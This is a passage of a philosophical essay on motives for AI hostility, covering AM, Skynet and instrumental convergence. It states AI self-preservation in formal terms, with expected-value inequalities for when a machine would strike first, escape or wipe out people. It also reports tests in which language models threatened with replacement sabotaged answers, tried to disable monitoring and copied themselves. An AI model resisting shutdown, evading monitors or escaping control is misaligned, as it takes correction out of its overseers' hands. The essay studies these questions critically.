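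In *Essay on Hatred*, the philosopher Aurel Kolnai (1935) treated hatred as more than a disposition. He called it a stance that partly structures the person who has it, and he associated this with depth and centrality. Anger can lack depth, as when parents are furious with a child they adore for doing something dangerous. Getting rid of a troublesome business rival may be central to a person's interests without being deep. HAL's killings are rather like the removal of a rival, but AM has organized its whole existence around hating people.

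According to Plough, Kolnai also thought that a hater sees the hated one as powerful, and as repulsive in essence rather than in behaviour. The repulsiveness fits AM well, but the power is harder to fit, because in Ted's account machines despise people as weak. Perhaps the relevant power is one that people used before the story starts, when they decided what kind of thing AM would be. Nothing AM has done since has changed that.

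### Whether AM's hatred fits its object

Szanto's argument that hatred never fits its object depends on what he calls the focus of an emotion, an idea he takes from Bennett Helm. The focus is the thing in the background that matters to a person and makes sense of their reaction. A father who is proud that his daughter has won a competition cares about how she is doing, so he ought not to be annoyed at having to attend the celebration. If he is, something is wrong with either the pride or the annoyance.

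Szanto concludes that an emotion is fitting only if its focus, the thing the person cares about, explains why this particular target deserves the reaction. The person's other emotions must also follow what happens to that focus. He thinks hatred fails both requirements. Someone who hates refugees in the name of a threatened national culture, for example, can't explain what a given refugee has to do with the threat.

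AM's hatred has a definite focus, its confinement, and AM can state exactly what its builders did. This makes AM seem like a counterexample, but its confinement doesn't explain why it hates the five prisoners. Ted mentions no part that any of them played in building AM, and Gorrister was a peace marcher.

AM also falls short on the second requirement. If it cared mainly about being trapped, its feelings should rise and fall with its chances of getting out or finding something worth doing. Ted describes no such hopes, even though the machine can conjure up a sun. Szanto says haters like this draw their energy from a commitment to the hatred itself and from the company of others who share it. AM has the commitment but no company, since it absorbed the only other machines of its kind, so it has to rely on its victims to keep the hatred alive.

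### From some humans to all of them

AM's grievance is weaker than it seems, even against its builders. Jean Hampton, whose account of moral injury Szanto discusses, held that one person morally injures another by intentionally treating them as worth less than they are. The people who built AM didn't know that it would wake up. They may have been careless, but that is a poor reason to hate them, let alone their whole species.

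Szanto thinks one kind of collective hatred can be fitting. Following the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid, he argues that we may rightly hate a corporation or institution that systematically harms people, provided that we don't also regard its members as evil. So AM could perhaps have hated the governments or armies that built it, and wanted them abolished, without wanting to hurt anyone who served in them. This does not extend to humanity, which is not an organization and never decided to build AM. Rival powers built the machines to fight one another. When AM killed everyone but the five, it also destroyed the institutions it might have had some reason to hate.

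AM could reply that its complaint is about human nature, since people build minds for war without asking what those minds might want, and someone else would have built one if the Americans hadn't. Ower reads AM somewhat similarly, as an enlarged image of its makers' fallen nature. But even if people do have this tendency, it is a reason to be wary of them and perhaps to stop them from building another AM, not a reason to blind Benny.

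A motive does not have to be justified to be possible, however, and people often hate a whole group for what a few members did. AM is unusual because it knows its prisoners intimately and so doesn't generalize out of ignorance. Ted describes AM walking through his mind, and it chose a different way to ruin each of them. It has all the information it could want about five individuals and still hates them as humans, though we sometimes hope that a very intelligent machine would be too well informed to be prejudiced.

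### Hatred or revenge

Aristotle says that an angry man wants his victim to suffer, while a hater wants his victim gone. AM does both, but the feelings behind its actions are the reverse of what Aristotle would expect. Ted says that it killed billions of people in rage and frenzy, though wanting people gone is Aristotle's mark of hatred. It then keeps five people alive to suffer, as an angry man would want, but AM calls this hatred, and Ted also calls it revenge.

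People who take revenge normally want to get even. In a book he wrote with Hampton, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy defended a retributive form of hatred, which he thought aimed to restore a moral balance by taking away well-being that the wrongdoer did not deserve. But he doubted that people often know enough about a wrongdoer to act on it. AM's treatment of the five can't restore a balance, because they didn't commit the wrong AM is avenging, and AM would never consider itself satisfied.

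AM's hatred is closer to Hampton's malicious hatred, which aims to degrade. She thought that this hatred often begins as resentment and takes over when resentment fails to repair the hater's sense of worth. AM repeatedly degrades its prisoners, turning a brilliant man into something like an ape and laughing at their attempts at intimacy, and it could not do this if they were dead.

AM's hatred includes a desire for revenge, but it continues after any ordinary revenge would have ended. AM's case also fits Hampton's view that malicious hatred defeats itself. After more than a century of cruelty, AM is no freer and seems to feel no better about itself.

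Ower goes further and argues that AM's hatred of Ted is really hatred of itself. AM amputates parts of its own circuitry, which Ower takes as a frustrated wish to die. Ted has a simpler explanation for the same dead machinery, which is that AM is a perfectionist and gets rid of its unproductive parts. Ower also thinks AM's fury at the killings shows that it envies the human ability to die, but AM would be furious anyway after losing four of the five people it exists to torment.

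### When the victims are gone

The killings expose a weakness in AM's motive. AM has built its life around hurting people, and only Ted is left. If he could die, AM would have nobody to hurt.

Hatred can survive the loss of its object. People hate the dead, and Szanto's earlier paper *In hate we trust* observes that hatred can pass between generations, long after the original harm has faded. If hate is a disposition, AM could keep it with nothing left to set it off. AM could also go over its memories, which would be a kind of indirect contact, and a computer's memories need not fade.

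If the last human died, AM would lose the ability to act on its hatred. How much this matters depends on what the hater wants. An agent that only wanted humans not to exist would then have what it wanted. It might have nothing left to do, but that is no more incoherent than finishing any other job. An agent that wanted humans to suffer would defeat its own aim by killing them all. If it thought ahead, it would keep some alive or even breed more. AM seems to understand this only partly, since it kills billions of possible victims in its first rage, then spares five and guards them carefully.

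Kolnai, as quoted by Salice, says that hatred always tends to annihilate particular creatures. According to Plough, he did not think this had to mean murder, only that the hater wants the other somehow gone. AM's hatred therefore need not lead it to kill Ted. By the end of the story, the Ted whom AM hated is largely gone, although he is still alive.

AM's hatred seems to pass the test of reflective stability, though only because AM has stopped wanting very much else. AM knows where the hatred came from and has seen that killing people did not free it. Someone who hated people in order to feel better would then have reason to stop. But AM no longer seems to want relief, and if it values hating for its own sake, learning that the hatred does it no good gives it little reason to stop.

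### What a machine would need

AM's hatred is easy to understand because Ellison gives AM a self, a grievance and a frustrated desire. A person kept in solitary confinement for no reason might come to hate the people responsible, and we follow AM's reasoning by imagining something similar. A real machine might not need all three in order to hate.

A machine would need a self to have a personal grievance, because it would have to represent itself as the one who had been wronged. But someone can hate on another's behalf. Hampton's moral hatred is a response to an immoral cause, and a machine might hate people for how they treat animals without thinking that they had mistreated it. And if it is possible to hate someone just for what they seem to be, hatred doesn't require a grievance. Without a grievance, though, it would be harder to explain why the machine hated humans in particular.

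AM's frustrated desire needs the most explanation. In Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde asks what motivates AM. She notes that machines in stories like this one usually acquire feelings and drives as soon as they become self-aware. She thinks a conscious machine without programmed-in emotions might more plausibly do nothing, because it wouldn't "feel like" wiping anyone out.

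She is right that becoming conscious would not make a machine want to wander. Ellison gives AM that wish because a human prisoner would have it. But her alternative assumes that only emotions can move a machine to act, and the coffee robot acts without any. AM was directing a war before it was conscious. If it had kept that goal and gained only self-awareness, it might have gone on killing people without hating anyone. To hate them, it would also have to want something they had denied it, and go on blaming them for a very long time.

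This makes AM an awkward case for the by-product claim. Fear doesn't explain its hatred, because the five can do nothing to it, and Ted never mentions a fear of being switched off. Selfishness explains a little more. AM is certainly selfish, since it cares about its own frustration and gives human interests no weight, but a selfish machine would have spent those 109 years improving its own life.

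A defender of the claim could cite Connolly's view that we hate whatever threatens our liberty or our vanity. AM has no liberty and, if Ower is right, feels inferior. This is the best case for counting AM on the defender's side, but Connolly was writing about threats, and nobody can threaten a liberty that AM never had. AM would fit if "selfishness" covered every hatred that starts with the hater's own disappointment. But so would almost anyone with a personal grudge, however much it harmed them, and the claim would no longer help us identify which machines to worry about. A machine can be disappointed without having evolved, as long as it wants something and can't get it.

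Ellison invented AM, so the story isn't evidence about whether frustration would make a real machine hateful. It does suggest that whether a remedy worked would depend on when somebody tried it. Just after AM woke up, something worthwhile to do might have been enough. A century later, AM is occupied with hating people, and it's not obvious that it would accept freedom if someone offered it.

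## Skynet: fear of being shut down as a reason to strike first

Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, kills most of humanity because people can switch it off, whereas AM torments five people who can do nothing to it. Skynet is probably the best-known fictional machine that kills for its own safety, so it is a good case for testing how far fear alone could push a machine towards exterminating humans.

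### The plug and the missiles

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the military trusted Skynet, a new network of defence computers, to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, not only those on the other side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds a trigger for the attack. Skynet takes control of strategic defence in early August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by launching nuclear missiles at Russia, because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in America.

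If Skynet is afraid, what it fears differs between the two films. In *The Terminator*, it seems to attack because people might threaten it one day. In *Terminator 2*, it attacks while its operators are trying to shut it down. The operators are described as panicking, but Skynet is not, and neither film gives it a grievance like AM's.

The novelist Peter Watts doubts that Skynet would have feared for its life. In *Pursuant to Last Post’s Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*, he says that our fears and desires come from brain structures that evolved over millions of years. Skynet has no limbic system, the brain structures most often associated with emotion, so it would not feel threatened as an animal does, however intelligent it was. He adds that neither intelligence nor self-awareness has to come with an agenda.

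Some of Watts's readers thought this missed the point. Thomas Hardman commented that a machine could decide by logic alone to destroy its rivals, if people were keeping it from running more economically. He called this "just bookkeeping". Another reader argued that a machine that understood it had goals would resist destruction, because being destroyed would keep it from achieving them.

Watts is right that intelligence does not supply an agenda. But the military gave Skynet one by building it to defend a country, and Skynet can't defend anything once it is off. Like the coffee robot, it can therefore have a reason to keep running without valuing its own existence. Watts gives good reason to doubt that Skynet was terrified, but a calm machine in its position might still have had reasons to attack.

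### Hobbes, Schelling and the burglar

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people quarrel for three main reasons: competition, glory and "diffidence", by which he meant distrust. Competition makes people attack for gain, glory for reputation, and diffidence for safety. Where no common power keeps the peace, two neighbours may both be content with what they have, but neither can be sure that the other is. Hobbes concluded that the most reasonable way for either to protect himself is to overpower the other first, even if neither hates the other or wants his land.

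The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument more exact in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each has a motive to fire first only because the other may have one. Schelling was mainly interested in the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had reason to fear a surprise nuclear attack.

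Schelling built a model to test whether these suspicions would feed on each other until a small chance of attack became a large one. He found that rational players instead switch from peace to war at a threshold. In the model, each side gets 1 if there is no war, 0.5 if it attacks by surprise, −0.5 if it is the victim, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known probability of attacking without good reason, perhaps through madness or by accident. If this probability is 0.2 on both sides, each does best by holding back and can work out that the other will too, so the suspicion goes no further. If it is above 0.5 on even one side, both sides attack.

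The situation changes if the householder would shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation. The burglar sees that he is nervous and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the householder further and increases the danger. A machine that doesn't get nervous might therefore be safer in a standoff than a frightened person.

But Schelling found that calm players can end up doing much the same thing if they rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely may sensibly set its system to react to weaker evidence. This makes a false alarm more likely, which gives the other side a reason to do the same. Skynet could get into this spiral without being able to feel fear if it required less and less evidence before treating a technician near the power supply as an attacker.

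### When striking first pays

A few symbols are enough to describe the machine's choice. If it waits, its operators shut it down with probability *p*, which is worth 0 to it, or leave it in peace, which is worth *V*. If it strikes, it wins with probability *q*, and victory is worth *S*. A failed strike is worth 0. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* on average and striking is worth *qS*, so the machine strikes when

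*qS* > (1 − *p*)*V*

Suppose a machine values peace at 100, victory at 60 because a war would destroy things it could use, and shutdown or defeat at 0. If a strike has an even chance of success, striking is worth 30. If the machine thinks the probability of shutdown, *p*, is 0.5, waiting is worth 50, so it waits. If it thinks *p* is 0.8, waiting is worth only 20, so it strikes. The two options are equally good at *p* = 0.7. If peace were worth 200 and nothing else changed, that threshold would rise to 0.85.

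The inequality has no term for what the machine feels. It also has no term for any value placed on people's suffering or deaths, so a machine that strikes for this reason harms people only as a means to an end.

Setting *p* to zero helps distinguish fear from other motives. A machine certain that nobody would shut it down would get 100 from waiting and 30 from striking, so if it cared only about its safety, it would leave people alone. If it attacked anyway, either it valued victory so much more than peace that it was willing to gamble, the motive Hobbes called competition, or it wanted people harmed.

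At the other extreme, *p* is close to 1 when the operators are about to shut the machine down. Waiting is then worth almost nothing to the machine, and even a strike that will probably fail looks better. Threats of punishment won't deter it, since it is about to lose everything anyway. The operators in *Terminator 2* put Skynet in this position while it controlled the nuclear missiles.

In practice, *p* would change while the machine was deciding. The operators are making a similar calculation, and the more they expect a strike, the more reason they have to shut the machine down quickly. Skynet might therefore have been safer without the missiles, if the operators could see that it was unable to strike. Schelling noticed that a player can benefit from being bad at surprise attacks, because the other side then has less reason to attack first. He compares the players to two distrustful partners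 who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they can't do business.

### Escaping and bargaining

So far the machine has had only two options, but a real machine might have more. It might copy itself to computers its operators don't know about, move out of their reach, or make a deal with them. Let *B* be the average value of the best of these options. The machine will choose that option when *B* is greater than both *qS* and (1 − *p*)*V*.

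In the example, striking is worth 30 however likely a shutdown is. An escape worth 20 would make no difference, because the machine would always do better by either waiting or striking. An escape worth 40 would rule out the strike, but the machine would stop waiting and leave once *p* passed 0.6, whereas without the escape it would wait until *p* passed 0.7.

A machine that fears being shut down will usually have more reason to escape than to strike first, because escaping tends to be easier than winning. To escape, it only has to get beyond the reach of the people who want to shut it down, whereas if it attacks, it has to defeat them and everyone who comes to help them. An attack also turns people who had no opinion about the machine into enemies.

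The evidence from existing systems is limited, but it fits this. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites tests in which researchers told language models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the monitoring, or copied what they took to be themselves to another server. These are ways to hide, resist or escape, not attacks on people, though the tests may not have given the models any way to attack.

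Skynet could also have bargained by threatening to launch the missiles if anyone tried to shut it down. Schelling writes about this kind of strategy, which uses the possibility of force to influence an opponent. A threat works only if it implies that an opponent who complies will be spared. Once Skynet had launched the missiles, it had much less to bargain with.

The operators could also have promised to store Skynet and restart it later. Schelling advises leaving a potential enemy some tolerable way out, in case he reacts "like a trapped lion". If the machine in the example believed such a promise and valued shutdown at 20 instead of 0, then at *p* = 0.8 waiting would be worth 36, and it would no longer strike. However, it would have to trust the operators to restart it, even though they could leave it off.

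However, operators have a good reason to block escape, because a machine that got away could gather resources and return with a better chance of winning. Blocking every exit prevents this but leaves a machine that expects shutdown with fewer alternatives to violence.

In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet's attack is harder to explain by fear of being shut down. Skynet has already spread through computers all over the world and has no central core to switch off, but it launches the missiles anyway. Perhaps it expects people to hunt it down one computer at a time. If so, it fears anyone who might join the hunt, rather than a few operators in a control room.

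### When safety would require extermination

Removing a threat seldom requires killing everyone who might be part of it. In the second film, only a few people could have switched Skynet off, and they needed access to particular equipment. Skynet could have locked them out or disabled the switch instead. Most of the people it killed, including many children, could not have done anything to it.

Salib and Goldstein give the best reason for a machine to attack humanity as a whole. If it killed only the one executive who tried to shut it down, many other people would come after it. A rational attacker would therefore try to disempower its opponents permanently, which extends Hobbes's advice to a whole species. But a machine could disempower people without killing them, so one that wanted only safety would need some further advantage from their deaths.

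Suppose Skynet has won, and victory is worth 60. If it kills the survivors, it keeps the 60. If it holds them captive, there is a one in ten chance that they will recover and destroy it, so captivity is worth 54 and killing them is better. But if their work adds 10 to the value of victory, captivity is worth 63 and becomes the better choice. In the films, Skynet does force some of its captives to work.

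For fear to justify extermination from the machine's point of view, several things would have to be true together:

- Almost any group of survivors could become dangerous again, and the machine can't tell which ones will.
- It can't make people harmless by disarming them, confining them or moving away from them, or doing so would cost it more than killing them.
- It can't rely on any agreement with them, or on threats to keep them in line.
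- It doesn't need living people to maintain its power supply and its hardware.
- Trying to kill everyone would not put it in more danger than it was in before.

The last condition is easy to overlook. People who learn that a machine means to kill them all have nothing to gain by waiting, so they will fight against almost any odds. In the films, they form the resistance that eventually defeats Skynet.

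The conditions are easier to meet if the machine expects to exist for a very long time, because small risks add up. A 1 per cent chance of destruction each year comes to about 63 per cent over a century. A machine that cared about the distant future might therefore refuse to accept a danger that most people would ignore. But it would also have a long time to find an easier way to protect itself than striking first, and it would have no reason to refuse one unless it was also hostile.

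### Making peace worth more to the machine

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask whether the law could prevent a conflict like this. They consider moderately powerful AIs that can reason about what we will do and have goals that conflict with ours. People can't reliably control such AIs, but the AIs can't be sure of defeating people. The AIs don't have to be conscious or hate anyone.

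Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI pursues the wrong goals, the company has a strong incentive to shut it down or reprogram it, and the government would support the company. The company gets most of the benefit of stopping the AI, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it, and shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack.

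| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The AIs do better by attacking whether or not the humans attack. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if the humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the humans don't. The same is true of the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

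The AI in this game has a reason to attack besides fear. Even if it is sure that humans will ignore it, it gains 2,000 by attacking, because it gets the resources they would have used. In Schelling's model, a player who is sure that the other will keep the peace prefers peace, so a believable reassurance could end the standoff with the burglar, but it would not be enough here. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, including some that would make peace each side's best choice as long as the other kept it. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a widely used model of conflict and the hardest kind to resolve. That choice makes sense for testing a remedy, but it also makes their prediction of war depend heavily on the payoffs they assume.

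An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be shut down. In the paper's model, humans would still make the AIs work mostly for human purposes and would get 3,500. The AIs would obey because they would get 1,500 by doing so and only 1,000 by fighting back. However, this depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking an opponent who doesn't attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount would give the AIs more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting and the humans more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AIs.

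The AIs might also doubt that people would go on respecting a right that cost them money. They would have more reason for doubt if people expected AIs to grow stronger, because people would then have a reason to attack while they still could.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But an AI could make ordinary bargains, such as providing a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power. Each bargain would leave both sides a little better off, and they argue that over many years the gains would add up to far more than either side could seize by force.

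This raises *V* in the first-strike inequality, and so raises the threshold, as when doubling the value of peace moved it from 0.7 to 0.85. It might also lower *p*, since people would be reluctant to shut down a valuable trading partner. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the threat of fines and other penalties could begin to deter it.

An AI could use its earnings to become more dangerous. Suppose that trade doubles the value of peace to 200, but the AI's new wealth raises its chance of winning to 0.9 and the value of victory to 120. Striking is now worth 108, and the AI strikes once *p* passes 0.46, which is worse than the original 0.7. Salib and Goldstein consider this possibility and reply that the incentives to cooperate are strong enough that the rights should, on balance, do good wherever they have any effect. That is true only if the value of peace keeps pace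 with the value of a strike, which a general argument about the benefits of trade can't guarantee.

People might also run out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at every job, its time might be so valuable that it would pay people to do the less important ones, as a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist. But the AI could also take the land and electricity that people use, and it might gain more from that than from hiring them. Salib and Goldstein accept that a very powerful AI might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear a fight.

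Salib and Goldstein compare their proposal for AI rights to the way trade discourages war between countries. Trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were important trading partners before 1914, and Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case of fighting a rival before it grew stronger. They think mutually beneficial rights avoid this problem, but people who expected an AI to overtake them might still value their own safety more than trade with it.

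The proposal also assumes that the machine wants something it can get peacefully. A contract might have satisfied Skynet if it only wanted to keep running, but it would be little use with AM. A machine that wanted people dead would have to leave them alive to keep the peace, and it might see little value in that, however much computing power it could buy.

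## Clarke and Yudkowsky: a machine without hatred, safe or deadly

AM hates people, and Skynet may fear them. Arthur C. Clarke and Eliezer Yudkowsky both thought that people who imagine such machines give them the motives of an evolved animal. Clarke concluded that intelligent machines would have no wish to attack us, while Yudkowsky came to think that a machine could kill everybody without hating anyone.

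### Clarke's friendly successors

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), published six years before HAL appeared on screen, Clarke dismissed the idea that intelligent machines must be hostile as too absurd to be worth refuting. He joked that only unintelligent machines could be malevolent, as anybody who has struggled with an outboard motor would agree. People who picture machines as enemies, he wrote, are "merely projecting their own aggressive instincts", which come from the jungle. Arsov's *Quotes* (2025) transcribes this passage from a 2000 paperback and notes many revisions to the 1962 text, but none here.

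Clarke had two reasons for his confidence. The first is that machines don't come from the jungle, so they inherit no aggressive instincts. This would explain why a machine had no urge to attack people, but not why it would help them or avoid harming them by accident. The second is that cooperativeness increases with intelligence. If so, a clever machine would be safe, but Clarke asserts this link without arguing for it.

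Clarke also didn't expect people to stay in charge, or even to last. In the same chapter, he writes that machines will take over, much as the first tool-users gave way to the more intelligent species that their tools helped to produce. Humanity might end up as a pampered specimen in a museum the size of the Earth. He did not mind this much, because no individual lives for ever and he saw no reason why a species should. His machines are therefore safe only in the sense that they won't start a war.

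### From no evolution to no ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar argument without Clarke's claim about cooperation. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepts the idea of a thinking machine, drawing on Thomas Hobbes's view that reasoning is a kind of calculation, but he objects to the assumption that such a machine would want to rule. In a passage that Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) reprints, he complains that people "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else.

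Pinker thinks the desire to dominate came from natural selection in humans. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him tracing despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. Shermer (2017) reports in *Apocalypse A.I.* that Pinker has also suggested AI might develop "along female lines" and have no desire to dominate anyone. But if goals are separate from intelligence, we have no more reason to expect a machine to resemble a peaceful woman than a violent man.

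In the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans are also intelligent, and they mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate is more closely associated with testosterone than with intelligence.

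They argue, roughly, that intelligence serves whatever goal an agent has. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection favoured ancestors that did. Natural selection never acted on AI systems, so they conclude that an AI will want these things only if somebody builds the desire in, and that nobody has a good reason to do that.

The elephants show that an intelligent animal need not be domineering, but not that a wish to survive or to have power can come only from instinct. The AI that steers its coffee robot clear of traffic keeps the robot safe without any such instinct.

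### A punch on the nose

Yudkowsky agreed with much of what Clarke said about projection and developed it in more detail. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for building an AI that would benefit people, Yudkowsky (2001) imagines someone punching an AI on the nose. A human victim's blood would race and his hands would form fists before he had thought about it. A young AI would only notice that something bad had happened, and perhaps decide not to stand there next time.

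An AI with more experience of people would work out that the man had aimed at its nose, so moving wouldn't help. It could try to block the fist, persuade the man not to punch, or find out what he wanted and deal with that. It might also ask him whether the punch was necessary and whether the AI should punch itself now and then.

Hitting back would not be an obvious idea to the AI, because by itself it just injures a person, which the AI has no reason to want. To see any point in it, the AI would have to understand that the man meant to harm it in particular, that the two were now opponents, as in a chess game, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back.

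Even the first of these is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky describes an AI that controls a city's traffic and needs computer memory to do so. A man who hates the AI pulls out some of the memory. The AI can tell that it has lost memory and that congestion will get worse, but it has no obvious way to know that the man was attacking it rather than the memory or the traffic.

If the AI did learn that retaliation sometimes works, it could rewrite itself to retaliate automatically or to want revenge for its own sake. Yudkowsky thinks it would almost certainly decide against this. A reflex might save between 0.01 and 1 per cent of the time that retaliation takes, but it would also make the AI retaliate when this made the traffic worse. Since the AI would judge the change by its present goal, it would keep retaliation as a means and use it only when it helped. Our ancestors had no such choice, because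 the instinct to retaliate evolved long before anyone could reason about it.

If this is right, Yudkowsky's AI would have a reason not to let fear turn into lasting hatred, a step the by-product claim depends on. It might attack people who threatened its goal, but it would lose interest in them once the threat had gone.

But he assumes a machine that can inspect its own goals and choose whether to change them. Most of a language model's habits come from training, which adjusts the model from outside without its approval. Training could therefore make retaliation a habit even if it served none of the model's goals. Yudkowsky raised another possibility in a footnote: a fairly stupid AI might get the idea of punching back from human literature, though it might equally try to strangle the man or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it.

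### Nobody at the centre

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about selfishness, which he defines as having a set of goals centred on oneself. Evolution selected individuals, so human desires tend to centre on "I". An AI's goals could be about traffic, or about the people around it, with no special place for itself. If someone pointed at such an AI and said "Look at that!", it might not assume that they meant the AI.

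Such an AI would still look after itself, much as Yudkowsky looks after his computer, because it would need its own parts to do its work. He denies that it would be like a saint who has overcome temptation, because evolution added self-concern to our minds and an AI that lacks it has nothing to suppress.

He also thinks it silly to expect an AI to rebel out of burning resentment, an emotion that people evolved for tribal politics. But he already allowed that an AI might try to exterminate humanity without hating it. Even then, he says, it would not make speeches about how people had become obsolete. The traffic AI might start running over pedestrians simply because it had never thought of this as bad.

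In 2001, however, Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful that a designer could prevent this. He discusses a sceptic who imagines an AI that, when asked to solve a hard mathematical problem, turns the whole Solar System into a computer, killing everyone. Yudkowsky replies that the example is frightening because everybody, including the sceptic, can see that this would be unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements could see it too.

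Yudkowsky later put more weight on the danger. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contains the best-known line in this argument, that the AI neither hates nor loves you but has other uses for your atoms. When he put a version of this to the economist Bryan Caplan, he added that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

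### The paperclip maximizer

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a general form, which people now call instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different terminal goals will tend to pursue many of the same instrumental ones. Bostrom's example is an AI that makes paperclips, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. The AI wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, and wants nothing else. It takes whatever action it expects to produce the most.
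2. It can't make paperclips while it is switched off, so it tries to stay on.
3. If somebody changed its goal to making staples, there would be fewer paperclips, so it protects its goal.
4. More metal, energy and computing power mean more paperclips. No number is ever enough, so it can always use more.
5. People use metal and energy, consist of usable atoms, and might switch the AI off.
6. If getting rid of people would gain more paperclips than it cost, the AI gets rid of them.

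In the version that Shermer quotes from a 2003 paper by Bostrom, the AI turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The AI doesn't have to be angry, frightened or proud to do this, and the example would work equally well with staples.

But the argument assumes that the AI has a goal with no upper limit, gives no weight to people, plans far ahead, and is powerful enough to carry out its plans. Critics have disputed all of these assumptions.

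In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces, Pinker calls a system that pursued paperclips while ignoring everything else "artificially stupid". This fits badly with his own view that goals are separate from intelligence, which implies that a machine could be brilliant at making paperclips and care about nothing else. His better point is that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power. That is a claim about the people who build machines, so it could be true even if the argument about paperclips were sound.

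The computer scientist Yorick Wilks doubts that machines will become powerful enough to threaten our survival. In *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, Wilks (2017) says that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* rests on an unsupported hypothesis that belongs more to science fiction than to AI. He accepts that AI may have bad social effects, and thinks the internet may already be an example, but he sees no reason to expect anything that would end civilization. If machines never become that capable, it hardly matters for our survival whether they would hate us. But his 2017 forecast is about ability, so it is not evidence of what a very capable machine would want.

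In *the selfish machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry questions whether an intelligent system needs goals of its own, since it might just sit idle. He also borrows from a Douglas Adams novel the example of a cow bred to want to be eaten, which comes to the table and offers itself to the diners. Boudry thinks AI developers should perhaps aim for a similar machine, one that never resists being switched off. The cow still has a reason to stay alive on the way to the restaurant, but its wish to survive ends when the diners want to eat it. A designer who could build a machine like this would therefore have little to fear from instrumental convergence.

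### The coffee robot and the off switch

Zador and LeCun's article led to a public argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a very simple model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best policy in this model is to press the button, although the robot has "No hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

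Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch it off. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves him alone and 1 if it presses the button. It would press the button even if the risk were one in a million, because nothing in the model counts against pressing it.

Zador replied that killing people is risky because others would retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5 per cent chance that somebody would destroy the robot before it delivered the coffee, pressing it would be worth only 0.95, and the robot would leave the person alone. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective. If the designers subtracted 10 for harming a person, pressing the button would be worth −9.

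Russell was right that no emotion is needed, though a modest penalty can change the robot's choice, as his critics said. Zador went further, arguing that killing all humans would almost never be the best plan. A very powerful robot could, for instance, put an impenetrable shield round its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid. As with Skynet, a machine whose only goal is to stay on has options short of extermination, but some would still leave people with no control over it.

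LeCun also said that the robot's interest in surviving disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of a task with a definite end, but not of the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is never complete.

Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether designers will think of all the harms that matter. LeCun said that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped choosing posts only to maximize clicks, and he offered this as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Russell took it as proof that a company had already put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting objectives right, but that Russell would not, because the remaining risk was to everyone's existence.

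### Whether staying on counts as fear

According to the by-product claim, hostility comes from fear and selfishness. If a robot protects itself only so that it can fetch coffee, is it afraid or selfish?

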